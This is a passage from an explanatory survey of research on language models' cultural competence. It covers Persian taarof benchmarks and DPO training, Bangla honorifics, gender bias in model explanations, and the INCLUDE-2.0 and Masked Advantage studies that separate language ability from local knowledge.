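A later study of a newer Dorna, *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026), found that training on Persian had changed the model's judgement of customs for the worse. The researchers wrote two short scenes for each of 81 Persian customs and superstitions. In one pair, an elderly aunt walks into a family gathering. The younger people stand up in one version and greet her from their seats in the other. The model has to say whether they followed Persian tradition. The study also had 100 multiple-choice questions about facts and 53 that required applying a custom to a new situation.

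| Task | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Dorna2, trained from it on Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts conduct that follows the custom | 63 | 91 |
| Rejects conduct that breaks the custom | 73 | 30 |
| Facts | 80 | 73 |
| Applying customs | 53 | 54 |

Dorna2 accepted 91% of the correct scenes and 70% of the incorrect ones. A test with only correct scenes would have shown a gain of 28 points, but across both kinds of scene the average score fell from 68% to 60.5%. Always answering yes would score 50%.

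The Persian training seems to have made the model much more inclined to say yes, but only slightly worse at telling good conduct from bad. Sakhaeirad and colleagues' conclusion that it damaged the model's reasoning may therefore be too strong. Psychologists use a measure called d′ to separate the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from a general readiness to say yes. The scores in the table give a d′ of 0.94 for Llama and 0.82 for Dorna2.

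The researchers suspect that Persian writing mostly mentions customs with approval, and that a model trained on it therefore learns to accept any scene containing a familiar custom. They did not check this against Dorna2's training text. This also can't be the whole explanation, because Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, which has no special Persian training, accepted 92% of the correct scenes and rejected only 31% of the incorrect ones.

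Training on a language can also fail to teach a norm for a simpler reason. Persian text collections contain little private conversation, and even when a conversation includes taarof, the model learns mainly what people said. The text rarely includes the replies that an Iranian would have found rude, or shows that they were rude.

### Training on the norm

Sadr and colleagues then trained Llama 3 on taarof directly. They set aside 105 scenes for testing and used the rest for training, keeping each scene and its variations in the same set. The 532 training examples were replies from the five models, labelled as appropriate or not, and further good and bad replies that GPT-4 wrote and the researchers filtered by hand.

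They first tried supervised fine-tuning, which uses only the good replies. Let x be the scene, y a reply, and π(y|x) the probability that the model gives to the whole reply, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training reduces

−ln π(y|x)

for each good reply. This is the same loss as in ordinary next-token training, but counted only on the reply. The model learns to imitate everything about the reply, including its length and wording, and nothing marks the refusal as the important part.

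The second method was DPO, which adds a bad reply to the same scene. For the taxi ride, the preferred reply could be "No, I couldn't possibly. Please, let me pay for your service." The rejected one could be "That's very kind, thank you so much!" Both are fluent and polite. They differ mainly in that one passenger insists on paying and the other accepts a free ride, so the model has to learn that difference to favour the right reply.

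Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, gave the loss for one pair as

L = −ln σ( β · [ ln( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − ln( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ] )

Here y_w is the preferred reply and y_l the rejected one. The model in training is π, and π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before DPO. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely a reply has become since training began. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy.

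At the start, the two models are identical, so both fractions are 1 and their logarithms are 0. Since σ(0) = 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. Suppose training makes the model three times as likely as before to insist on paying and a third as likely to accept the free ride. The difference in brackets is then ln 3 − ln(1/3) = 2.20. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to −ln σ(0.22) = 0.589.

The formula comes from an older and more complicated method. Developers used to train a separate model to give each answer a score, called a reward, and then train the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the ideal result of that process would satisfy

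r(x, y) = β · ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · ln Z(x)

where r is the reward and Z(x) is a quantity that is very hard to calculate but depends only on the scene. They then put this into the Bradley–Terry model, the formula behind the Basque arena, in which only the difference between two scores matters. Both replies belong to the same scene, so Z(x) cancels, and what remains is the DPO loss. The language model's own probabilities can therefore do the work of the separate scoring model.

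Each training step is larger when the model currently ranks the pair incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make a model's output incoherent.

### What the gains are worth

On the taarof cases in the test set, Llama's score rose from 37.2% to 59.0% with supervised fine-tuning and to 79.5% with DPO. The paper's summary lists these gains as 21.8% and 42.3%, but those figures are percentage points. The relative gains are 59% and 114%.

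The researchers also left the model unchanged and put twelve examples in the prompt, one for each topic in the test. This gave 57.6%. Sadr and colleagues publish only percentages, but all of them fit a test set with 78 taarof cases and 27 direct ones, so the number of replies that met the expectation can be calculated.

| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Taarof cases, of 78 | Direct cases, of 27 |
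|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29 | 17 |
| Twelve examples in the prompt | 45 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 46 | 21 |
| DPO | 62 | 19 |

Supervised fine-tuning beat twelve examples in the prompt by only one reply, so it was hardly worth the extra work. DPO beat supervised fine-tuning by a more substantial 16 replies. The DPO model also got slightly better at the direct cases, so its gain did not come from refusing everything. The evidence on that point is thin, however. If each original scene stayed with its two variations, the 27 direct cases come from only nine originals and the 78 taarof cases from 26.

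The experiment does not compare the two methods fairly, because supervised fine-tuning went through its data ten times and DPO three times, with different software and settings. After supervised fine-tuning, the model scored 93.5% on the taarof cases it had trained on but 59.0% on new ones, which suggests that it had memorized much of the training set. Fewer passes might have worked better.

GPT-4 produced two thirds of the scenes, wrote some of the training replies, and graded the final test. A model trained this way could learn what GPT-4 accepts as taarof, which is not necessarily what an Iranian would accept. In one scene, a professor at a university in Iran invites students to a Thanksgiving dinner. The American holiday probably came from one of GPT-4's variations, and the reviewers did not remove it.

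The grading could also miss strange replies. In one scene, a friend at a cinema offers to pay for the popcorn. After DPO, Llama insisted on paying and explained, "You're a guest in our home," even though the two were at a cinema. GPT-4 accepted the reply because it insisted on paying, as the note required. Sadr and colleagues do not report having Persian speakers rate the trained model's replies, which would have been the obvious check.

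The test also ends after one reply, while taarof usually takes several. Sakhaeirad and colleagues describe a guest who refuses food twice and accepts the third offer. A model that never stopped refusing would do just as well on TaarofBench's opening offers as one that accepted at the right point. The training replies were also in English, and the researchers do not report how the trained model behaves in Persian, the language in which most people would need it to handle taarof.

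Llama's 79.5% after DPO is close to the native speakers' 81.8%, but the model and the speakers answered different sets of scenes, and with 78 cases the model's true score could easily be 9 points higher or lower. The size of the improvement is better evidence than the final score. A few hundred examples of good and bad conduct taught Llama much more taarof than Part AI's general Persian training had taught Dorna.

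### Too much politeness in Bangla

In Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh, models are often too polite rather than not polite enough. The language has three words for "you": *apni* for elders, strangers and people in authority, *tumi* for peers and familiar people, and *tui* for close friends, siblings and children. For *BanglaSocialBench*, Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,719 scenes and puzzles written by native speakers, 590 of which required choosing the right "you".

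On the questions about how to address people, which covered titles and family terms as well as words for "you", scores ranged from 46% for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to 81% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Random guessing would get 42% of the "you" questions right, because some have two acceptable answers. Most models' mistakes were mainly using the formal *apni* where a Bangladeshi would say *tumi* or *tui*, especially when an older person was speaking to a younger one. They rarely made the opposite mistake.

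Sijan and colleagues suggest that the models learned mostly from formal or translated Bangla. If so, adding more newspaper text to the training data could make the problem worse. They propose DPO with preference pairs based on the mistakes they found, but have not tried it. Sadr and colleagues used a similar method for taarof.

Persian speakers can also mix formal and familiar address. They can show respect by using a plural pronoun for one person, and signal closeness at the same time by breaking the usual agreement between that pronoun and the rest of the sentence. Mohammadi (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Double Mismatches?*, found that GPT-4 used the respectful plural correctly but did not produce this mixed form. Iranians use it in everyday speech, but it is rare in text.

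Honorifics are easier to check than taarof because they leave visible marks in a sentence. *LoCar* (2026), a study of car assistants, found that model judges confused two closely related polite forms in Korean. Agreement between the judges and people rose from 0.69 to 0.94 once a simple program checked the word endings. A program like this could not check the reply in the taxi, because insisting on paying has no special word ending.

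*Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (Braun, 2026) leaves open whether models learn honorifics more easily than indirectness. Braun tested whether a Japanese model with 1.5 billion parameters changed its preferred wording when the social situation changed. The model did so on 93% of the items about honorifics but only 43% of those about indirect refusals. However, Braun attributes the low figure to a fault in the test, which mixed up politeness with reply length. The test was also small, with 56 items of each type.

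Larger and newer models generally do better on these tests. On the Bangla questions about forms of address, Gemma 3 scored 55% with 12 billion parameters and 73% with 27 billion. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored about 95% on one of its tasks, while three models built for Arabic, each with 7 billion parameters, scored between 34% and 50%. The size difference makes this a poor test of Arabic training, but developers who need a model with good Arabic manners should not assume that a small national model will have them. Because newer models generally do better, the 2024 scores on TaarofBench probably understate what the best current models can do.

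### Stereotypes and a single norm

Whether a model replies as expected can also depend on the user's gender when it should not. Sadr and colleagues made 110 pairs of taarof scenes that differed only in one person's gender. GPT-4o gave the expected reply in 43.6% of scenes when the user was a woman and 30.9% when the user was a man. Claude's scores were 46.4% and 32.7%. Some studies find that Iranians use more taarof with women, so part of the difference could reflect real behaviour, but the expected reply in these scenes was the same for both genders.

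The models' explanations are more worrying. When a woman offered to pay for dinner, GPT-4o insisted on paying, saying it was customary "for the man to cover the meal", although nobody had told it that it was playing a man. When a female colleague offered to share her lunch, it declined, saying that sharing food would be inappropriate "given our genders". Both replies do roughly what taarof requires, so a judge that checks only whether the model insisted or refused could mark them correct. Some non-Iranian participants also argued that men should pay or carry the heavy bag.

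Adapting a model to a culture can also narrow its picture of that culture. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026) studied how Gemini, Claude and GPT models rewrote mathematics problems to suit different countries. The variety of names, foods and places fell in all 21 combinations of language and model. The average loss was about 0.2 bits of entropy, a measure that is highest when many options appear equally often. This is like losing 13% of the options from a list in which all are equally common. Each rewritten problem may look suitably local, but a pupil who works through a whole book of them will see the same names, foods and places more often.

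*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) found that naming a culture in an English prompt gave more stereotypical answers than asking in the local language without naming the culture. This is another reason for users who can write Persian to prefer it when they want a model to follow Persian manners.

TaarofBench treats taarof as more uniform than it is. Native speakers departed from its written expectation in 18% of the taarof cases, so a model trained until it scored 100% would follow the ritual more strictly than Iranians do. According to one of the sources for the benchmark's scenes, speakers sometimes reject the ritual at the outset to take the pressure off and get a sincere answer. Sakhaeirad and colleagues acknowledge that their own test has a similar limit, because their view of the standard custom may leave out differences between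 regions, classes and generations.

Sometimes the written norm is bad advice. In one scene, a boss invites the team for sushi and the model plays an employee with a seafood allergy. According to the note, the employee should avoid direct requests or keep dietary needs private at first. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama accepted but said it would look for a restaurant that served sushi without seafood, which counted as a failure. Most people would want an assistant to put the allergy first.

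Sijan and colleagues partly solve the problem of a single norm by letting annotators mark two forms of "you" as acceptable, which they did for 157 of the 590 scenes. A model passes if it chooses either form. But five of the six models whose probabilities the researchers could read still put practically all the probability on one form in the typical question where two were acceptable.

A national norm can also favour the majority within a country. Muslims and Hindus in Bangladesh use different words for some relatives, and when the models mixed them up, they more often gave Muslim terms to people the scene identified as Hindu. Persian raises the same problem across borders, because people in Afghanistan and Tajikistan also speak varieties of it. A study by Arnob and Mahi in *The Proceedings of the First Workshop on NLP and LLMs* (Merchant and Megerdoomian, 2026) found that almost all the open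 models it tested failed on Tajik, which uses the Cyrillic alphabet. A model trained on Iranian manners could handle both the language and the customs of these speakers badly.

*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) argues that taarof is too narrow a subject for judging whether a model fits a culture as a whole. This is a fair objection to using a TaarofBench score as a measure of a model's overall fit with Iranian culture, but a narrow test can still show whether training changed one particular behaviour.

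Sadr and colleagues recommend letting users control how far a system adapts to a culture, instead of guessing from their background. It also helps to distinguish understanding taarof from practising it. An assistant advising a passenger in Iran should recognise that a driver's refusal of money is probably ritual. But if the assistant offers to book the taxi and the passenger says no, it should not offer twice more.

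## Two exam studies that separate language ability from local knowledge

A model may miss a Ghanaian school exam question written in Twi because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it processes Twi poorly. The wrong answer alone doesn't show which, but the two problems require different training text. Two studies from 2026 try to separate these causes by asking models the same questions in the original language and in English. Both use multiple-choice questions about facts, so neither tests how models behave in conversation, such as how they handle taarof.

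### Four types of knowledge

Local exams are a good source of questions because people in each country wrote them for their own students and workers. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) collected 197,243 exam questions in 44 languages, but it labelled whole exams as regional or general, not individual questions. GPT-4o did worse on regional history than on general history in every language with both kinds of exam, except Telugu.

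A larger successor, *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, November 2026), contains more than 220,000 four-option questions from 86 countries in 91 languages, 32 of them African. About 78% of the questions are new. Each question has one of four labels.

| Type | The correct answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | is the same everywhere | a law of physics |
| Region-conditional | depends on the country | the voting age |
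| Region-anchored | concerns one place and is widely documented | a country's capital |
| Region-embedded | concerns one place and appears mainly in local-language or specialized sources | the name of a traditional instrument |

A question about the voting age in Estonia is region-conditional even though it names one country, because the answer varies by country. The last three types together are called region-specific.

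GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that was also one of those tested, applied the labels. Two people independently labelled a sample of 100 questions. GPT-5.5's labels matched theirs 79.5% of the time on average, slightly more often than the two people's labels matched each other (76%).

Using GPT-5.5 as the labeller could still affect the results. A regional fact counts as region-anchored if English reference works reliably record it, and as region-embedded if they don't. If GPT-5.5 tends to label facts it doesn't recognize as missing from those works, the region-embedded questions will be hard for GPT-5.5 partly because of how they were labelled. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that the label rests on a belief about where the evidence is, and they would like an independent measure.

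### A 14.5-point drop on local facts

The study tested four frontier models (some of the most capable available at the time) and a range of open models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with every language weighted equally. Every column except the last covers questions in the original language.

| Model | Region-agnostic | Region-conditional | Region-anchored | Region-embedded | All | All, in English |
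|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 77.7 | 86.4 | 75.2 | 79.7 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.2 | 86.1 | 72.5 | 77.5 | 71.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 83.3 | 67.0 | 74.5 | 70.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1 | 64.8 | 79.4 | 62.5 | 70.1 | 66.8 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 70.9 | 66.5 | 80.0 | 57.0 | 67.3 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 37.5 | 36.9 | 38.4 | 29.5 | 34.7 | 47.0 |

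All four frontier models beat every open model in the original languages. Gemma 4, the best open model, was 12.4 points behind Gemini but only 2.8 behind GPT-5.4-mini. Newer frontier models have come out since, and the researchers ran GPT-5.5 with its reasoning effort set to low, so these scores probably understate what the best models can do now.

The frontier models scored 14.5 points lower on average on region-embedded facts than on region-anchored ones, with drops ranging from 11.2 points for Gemini to 16.9 for GPT-5.4-mini. A model can therefore answer questions about a country's capital and wars quite well and still be much less reliable on its instruments and folk customs. Tests translated from English can miss this kind of weakness. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) found in *Gold vs. Translation* that a translated general-knowledge test added no significant information about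 how well 29 models answered factual questions about Sweden, once they accounted for model size and Swedish reading comprehension.

The open models dropped by almost the same amount, 14.4 points on average, but point drops understate the decline of weak models, which start closer to the score they would get by guessing. Llama lost only 8.9 points, yet its score after correction for guessing fell by two thirds, from 0.18 to 0.06. Gemini's corrected score fell by 18%, from 0.82 to 0.67.

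Weak command of the languages is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop, because the frontier models' average drop was even larger in English, at 20.9 points, and all these models handle English well. Some of the drop may come from the exams themselves, since the questions differ in subject and difficulty as well as in type. The frontier models also did worse on region-agnostic questions than on region-anchored ones, which probably reflects those differences rather than a weaker knowledge of general subjects.

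### Asking each question twice

Each question has an English translation, also by GPT-5.5, so a model can get it right in both languages, in only one, or in neither. The table divides the region-specific questions this way. The first and last columns are calculated by subtraction from Romanou and colleagues' published scores.

| Model | Right in both | Right only in the original | Right only in English | Wrong in both |
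|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.3 | 13.6 | 3.8 | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 18.8 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53.2 | 11.7 | 7.8 | 27.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 19.9 | 13.0 | 24.0 | 43.1 |

If a model answers an exam question correctly only in English translation, it probably knows the fact but has trouble with the original language. If it answers correctly only in the original language, it may recall the fact more easily in that language, or the translation may be flawed. If it is wrong in both, it probably doesn't know the fact.

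Any single correct answer could also be luck. A model that guessed independently on each version of a question would be right only in the original language on 18.75% of questions and only in English on another 18.75%. Llama's 13.0% in the second column is therefore weak evidence that it has local knowledge it can't use in English.

All four frontier models did better on region-specific questions in the original language, by 4.3 to 9.7 points. Eighteen of the 20 open models did better in English, by up to 11.0 points. Of 355 combinations of a frontier model and a language, 210 showed a statistically significant difference, and in 208 of those the model did better in the original language. Asking about local life in the local language is thus likely to work better with a frontier model, while asking in English may work better with a small open model.

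Romanou and colleagues also checked whether switching from English to the original language causes more errors on local facts than on other facts. They calculated the share of questions that a model answered correctly in English but got wrong in the original language. For Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, this share was 32.7% on region-specific questions and 26.9% on region-agnostic ones, and this difference of 5.8 points was the largest for any model. Most of these errors therefore came from a general difficulty with the language.

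### Facts that no model seems to know

Better language ability would probably not help models answer some questions. Romanou and colleagues call a question "knowledge-dark" if the models as a group did no better than guessing in either language. Among region-anchored and region-embedded questions, 13.6% were knowledge-dark overall, compared with 34.2% for Ghana and 30.0% for Nigeria, each with thousands of questions. A few other countries had similar shares but far fewer questions.

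This fits earlier evidence about the original INCLUDE. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) manually sorted a large Qwen3 model's mistakes in 11 languages and found that they came from missing facts, not from misunderstanding the questions.

Not every dark question shows missing knowledge, however. Models that simply lacked a fact would guess and be right about a quarter of the time. On almost half of Ghana's dark questions and most of Qatar's, the models did significantly worse than that, so many of them must have favoured the same wrong option. They may share a misconception, or the answer key may be wrong.

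The Galician results are another reason to suspect the answer keys. No model scored above 31.7% on the 350 Galician questions, which is barely better than guessing, even though Galician is closely related to Portuguese and Spanish. Faulty data seems more likely than near-total ignorance. Native speakers checked that the questions matched the source documents, but that check would not catch mistakes in the documents themselves.

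### Larger models and shared languages

Larger open models were more accurate, but Romanou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that size narrows the gap between English and other languages. They tested this on region-agnostic questions with a statistical model of log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability of a correct answer. For a language model of average size, moving from English to the original language lowered the log-odds by 0.371, which would reduce a 50% chance of a correct answer to 41%.

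The estimated effect of model size on this penalty was +0.079, which would mean the penalty shrinks slightly as models grow. But the 95% interval ran from −0.214 to +0.447, so the data are also compatible with a penalty that grows with size or one that shrinks substantially. A team choosing an open model should check the model's scores in the language the team needs instead of assuming a bigger model has eliminated the penalty.

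Gemini, the best model overall, came first in 55 of the 91 languages. Another model scored higher in the other 36, although the difference was statistically significant in only eight. Some of these wins mean little. For instance, in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters scored 27.0% and Gemini 23.3%, and guessing would get 25%.

The effect of asking in the local language can also differ between places that share a language. Asking region-specific questions in Spanish instead of English raised scores by only 0.2 points, averaged over 22 models and the Spanish-speaking countries with enough questions. Scores rose 2.3 points on questions from Costa Rica and fell 4.4 on those from Panama, though Panama had only 40 questions. Asking in Chinese raised scores by 3.6 points on questions from mainland China and lowered them by 1.2 on those from Hong Kong.

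These figures show where the local language helps, but they don't measure models' knowledge of each place. Romanou and colleagues warn against comparing knowledge across countries because each country's exams cover different subjects at different levels. The results therefore can't show whether a Panamanian gets worse answers than a Spaniard, but they do show that a single figure for Spanish, as for French, would be wrong for some of its speakers.

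### Subtracting the language gap

The second study, *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, June 2026), covers 79 models and 13 languages other than English. It tests whether a model recalls local facts more easily in the local language, after controlling for general language ability.

The researchers used two sets of questions for each language. The 2,058 culture-neutral questions came from *Global MMLU* (2024), a test translated from English. The cultural questions came from local exams and other regional collections, such as INCLUDE. There were between 73 of these (in Japanese) and 1,000 (in Chinese, Hindi and Korean). Claude Sonnet 4 translated the cultural questions into English.

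The analysis uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, P is 50%. This is the Bradley–Terry formula behind the Basque arena, with a question in place of the second chatbot.

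A model has a separate θ for each set of questions in each language, but a question has the same b in both languages. The log-odds of a correct answer are θ − b. Subtracting the log-odds in English from those in the local language therefore cancels b and leaves the difference between the two abilities. Zhang and colleagues define three gaps:

GlobalGap = θ(neutral, local language) − θ(neutral, English)

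LocalGap = θ(cultural, local language) − θ(cultural, English)

KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

A negative GlobalGap or LocalGap means that the model did better in English. GlobalGap is supposed to measure general command of the language. LocalGap reflects both that command and any advantage in recalling local facts, so subtracting GlobalGap from LocalGap should leave only the advantage.

These are the averages for languages grouped by how many digital resources they have, from fewest to most.

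| Languages | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | +0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | +0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | +0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | +0.77 |

For Telugu and Nepali, the subtraction is −0.27 − (−1.22) = +0.95. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a culture-neutral question correctly in English, its log-odds fall from 0 in English to −1.22 in the local language, and its probability of a correct answer falls to 1 / (1 + e^1.22), or 23%. For a cultural question that also starts at 50% in English, the log-odds in the local language fall only to −0.27, and the probability to 43%.

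| Chance of a correct answer in English | Culture-neutral question, in Telugu or Nepali | Cultural question, in Telugu or Nepali |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% | 43% |
| 80% | 54% | 75% |

If weak Telugu or Nepali were the only influence, scores would fall equally far on both kinds of question. The KnowledgeGap is the difference between 23% and 43%, or between 54% and 75%. English still gave better results on both kinds, so a Telugu speaker using a typical model in the study would not get a better answer about local life by asking in Telugu, although she would lose less than on a physics question.

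KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of model-language pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often have an advantage on local facts when asked in the local language, but that their weaker command of the language hides it. LocalGap became positive where this weakness was smaller, as in Chinese and French. The closed frontier models also did better in the local language on most of the cultural questions, which agrees with INCLUDE-2.0.

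KnowledgeGap also varied with a model's country of origin. Six Chinese models averaged +1.44 in Chinese, compared with +0.74 for the other models. Two models from the United Arab Emirates averaged +1.25 in Arabic, compared with +0.65 for the others. The samples are small, but developers plausibly include more text about their own region.

The formula does not correct for guessing, which can produce a KnowledgeGap when the true value is zero. Suppose that, without guessing, a model can answer 60% of the neutral questions in English and 30% in Telugu, and 30% of the harder cultural questions in English and 11% in Telugu. On the log-odds scale, both gaps between the languages are about −1.25, so the KnowledgeGap should be zero. If the model also picks at random among four options on the rest, it scores 70% and 47.5% on the neutral questions, and 47.5% and 33% on the cultural ones. The gaps become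 −0.95 and −0.60, and the KnowledgeGap becomes +0.35. Zhang and colleagues excluded models that scored 35% or less on any set, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

### Models adapted to one region

Zhang and colleagues also tested five models that developers had adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic. The last column compares each model's KnowledgeGap with the average for general models in the same language.

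| Model | Language | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap | Difference from general models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krikri-8B | Greek | −0.44 | +0.39 | +0.83 | +0.32 |
| Meltemi-7B | Greek | −0.47 | +0.48 | +0.94 | +0.44 |
| Bielik-Minitron-7B | Polish | −0.41 | +0.75 | +1.16 | +0.40 |
| PersianMind | Persian | −0.55 | +0.14 | +0.69 | −0.16 |
| AceGPT-v2-8B | Arabic | −0.23 | +0.31 | +0.54 | −0.16 |

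All five adapted models did better on cultural questions in their own language than in English. Each also had a smaller English advantage on neutral questions than the general models did. But only the Greek and Polish models had a KnowledgeGap above the general models' average. The researchers suggest that adaptation added cultural knowledge in those two languages, while in Persian and Arabic it mainly improved the models' language ability. Training on Persian likewise did little to improve Dorna's understanding of taarof, although that test measured conduct rather than knowledge.

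The table is weaker evidence about adaptation than it looks, because it has no scores from before the training. It compares each adapted model with an average of other models, many of them much larger. If adaptation only made a model worse at cultural questions in English, its LocalGap and KnowledgeGap would both rise without any gain for Greek speakers. The Estonian and Basque teams avoided this uncertainty by publishing scores in each language from before and after training.

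The Polish result is also imprecise. It rests on 75 cultural questions, so a single score could easily be off by 11 percentage points.

### Which way the translators worked

In *The Masked Advantage*, the neutral questions were translated from English into the local language, and the cultural questions were translated from the local language into English. Models were given both the original and the translated versions.

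Suppose that translation makes a question somewhat harder to answer, because of mistakes, awkward phrasing or lost hints. Let p be the model's real language gap and k its real advantage in recalling local facts in the local language. Let t_out be the ability lost by translating out of English, and t_in the ability lost by translating into it. Then

GlobalGap = p − t_out

LocalGap = p + k + t_in

KnowledgeGap = k + t_in + t_out

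The subtraction removes p, as intended, but it also adds the two translation losses together, so even a model with no real advantage (k = 0) would have a positive KnowledgeGap.

Zhang and colleagues assume that a question is equally difficult in every language. To support this, they had native speakers rate the English translations of the cultural questions and kept only the good ones. The share of bad translations ranged from none in Telugu to 7% in Nepali. The hired raters took about two hours per set, so if one person rated 1,000 questions in that time, each question got about seven seconds. They describe no similar check of the neutral questions and do not list the direction of translation among the study's limitations. The estimates that follow are an analysis of published figures, not findings of either team.

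INCLUDE-2.0 is a useful comparison because all its questions, including the region-agnostic ones, were originally written in the local language. In *The Masked Advantage*, no model had a positive GlobalGap in any language. In INCLUDE-2.0, three of the four frontier models did better in the original language than in English even on region-agnostic questions, by 5.6 points for Gemini, 2.7 for GPT-5.5 and 1.0 for Claude. GPT-5.4-mini did 1.1 points worse. The English translations probably lowered Gemini's score somewhat, since it is unlikely to understand physics better on average across 91 languages than in English.

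Some questions may make no sense when translated into English, such as one about the correct spelling of a Polish word. Language and linguistics is the largest subject in INCLUDE-2.0, with 28,000 questions, but the study does not report how these questions divide among the four types.

Other studies give an idea of how much translation can matter:

- Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, examined 250 school mathematics problems that professionals had translated from English. One German version asked how many girls were in the scouts instead of how many were not. GPT-5 scored 17.6 points lower in French than in English. Reading French number formats correctly recovered about 10 points and correcting the questions another 8.4, which left a gap of 1.2.
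- Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, linked translation errors to drops of about 6 to 8 points on machine-translated tests in European languages. This was after allowing for whether the model could answer the English version.
- *CulturALL* (2026) found that a model scored 8.08 points lower on cultural questions in English translation than in the original languages. The researchers suspect that translation loses cultural nuance, but the result would look the same if the model recalled the facts better in the local language.

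A drop of 6 to 8 points from 50% lowers the log-odds by 0.24 to 0.32. If every question in both of Zhang and colleagues' sets contained such an error, the KnowledgeGap would rise by 0.48 to 0.65, compared with an average KnowledgeGap of about 0.75 across the 13 languages. Most questions presumably contain no serious error, so errors of this size can't explain the whole average gap. But errors could be more damaging in Telugu or Nepali, where the KnowledgeGap is largest, than in European languages.

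The local-language advantage also persists with careful human translation. For *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) had people write questions on local topics in 30 languages and other people translate them into English. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 6.1 points higher in the original languages than in English, and GPT-4o scored 3.1 points higher. Human translations can lose hints too, but they should contain fewer outright mistakes than machine translations. Every model in the study had a lower average score with machine translations than with human ones.

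### The same subtraction with one direction of translation

The published INCLUDE-2.0 scores allow a more direct check. Both kinds of question were translated from the local language into English, so any translation loss common to both cancels out. The table shows how much better each model did in the original language than in English on each kind of question, in percentage points. The last column approximates KnowledgeGap as the difference between the two gaps in log-odds.

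| Model | Region-agnostic | Region-specific | Approximate KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +5.6 | +9.7 | +0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.7 | +7.2 | +0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.0 | +4.9 | +0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −1.1 | +4.3 | +0.25 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | −1.2 | +3.8 | +0.22 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | −16.3 | −11.0 | +0.20 |

The result is positive for all 23 models with published scores on both kinds of question, and it stays positive after a correction for guessing. It ranges from 0.11 to 0.34 and averages 0.22. This supports Zhang and colleagues' main claim that models lose less on local facts than on other facts when they are tested in the local language instead of English. But 0.22 is less than a third of their average of 0.75. From a starting score of 50%, 0.22 is a difference of about 5 percentage points, and 0.75 is a difference of about 18.

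Translation direction is not the only possible reason for the difference. The two studies also used different models and languages, and INCLUDE-2.0 covers many African languages in which most models score close to chance. Averaging scores over such different languages also tends to shrink gaps in log-odds. In INCLUDE-2.0, models could reason before answering, while most models in the other study had to choose an option immediately.

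The remaining 0.22 may not come entirely from knowledge. A physics problem loses little when translated into English, but the name of a local dish may have several English spellings or none. If region-specific questions lose more in translation than region-agnostic ones, the KnowledgeGap includes that extra loss. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, though its direction is fairly secure.

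This problem affects comparisons between models in the same language less, because every model was given the same translations. The finding that Chinese models have a larger KnowledgeGap in Chinese than other models do should therefore be more reliable than the average of 0.75.

Researchers could settle much of this with existing questions. INCLUDE-2.0 contains all 13 languages in *The Masked Advantage*, so they could run the same models on its region-agnostic questions instead of the Global MMLU ones. The results would show how much of the KnowledgeGap remains when every question was originally written in the local language.

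## One global model for every country: OpenAI's localization and its test for India

In INCLUDE-2.0, frontier models answered more exam questions correctly in the original languages than any open model. A government could reasonably use one of these models and ask its developer for local adjustments, instead of paying a university to retrain a smaller one. OpenAI now offers governments this kind of arrangement.

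### What OpenAI will change for a country

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets out the company's rules for localization, its term for adapting its models to a country. It argues that few countries can develop a frontier model, so most should adapt the best one available. In Estonia, OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students that includes the local curriculum and teaching methods.

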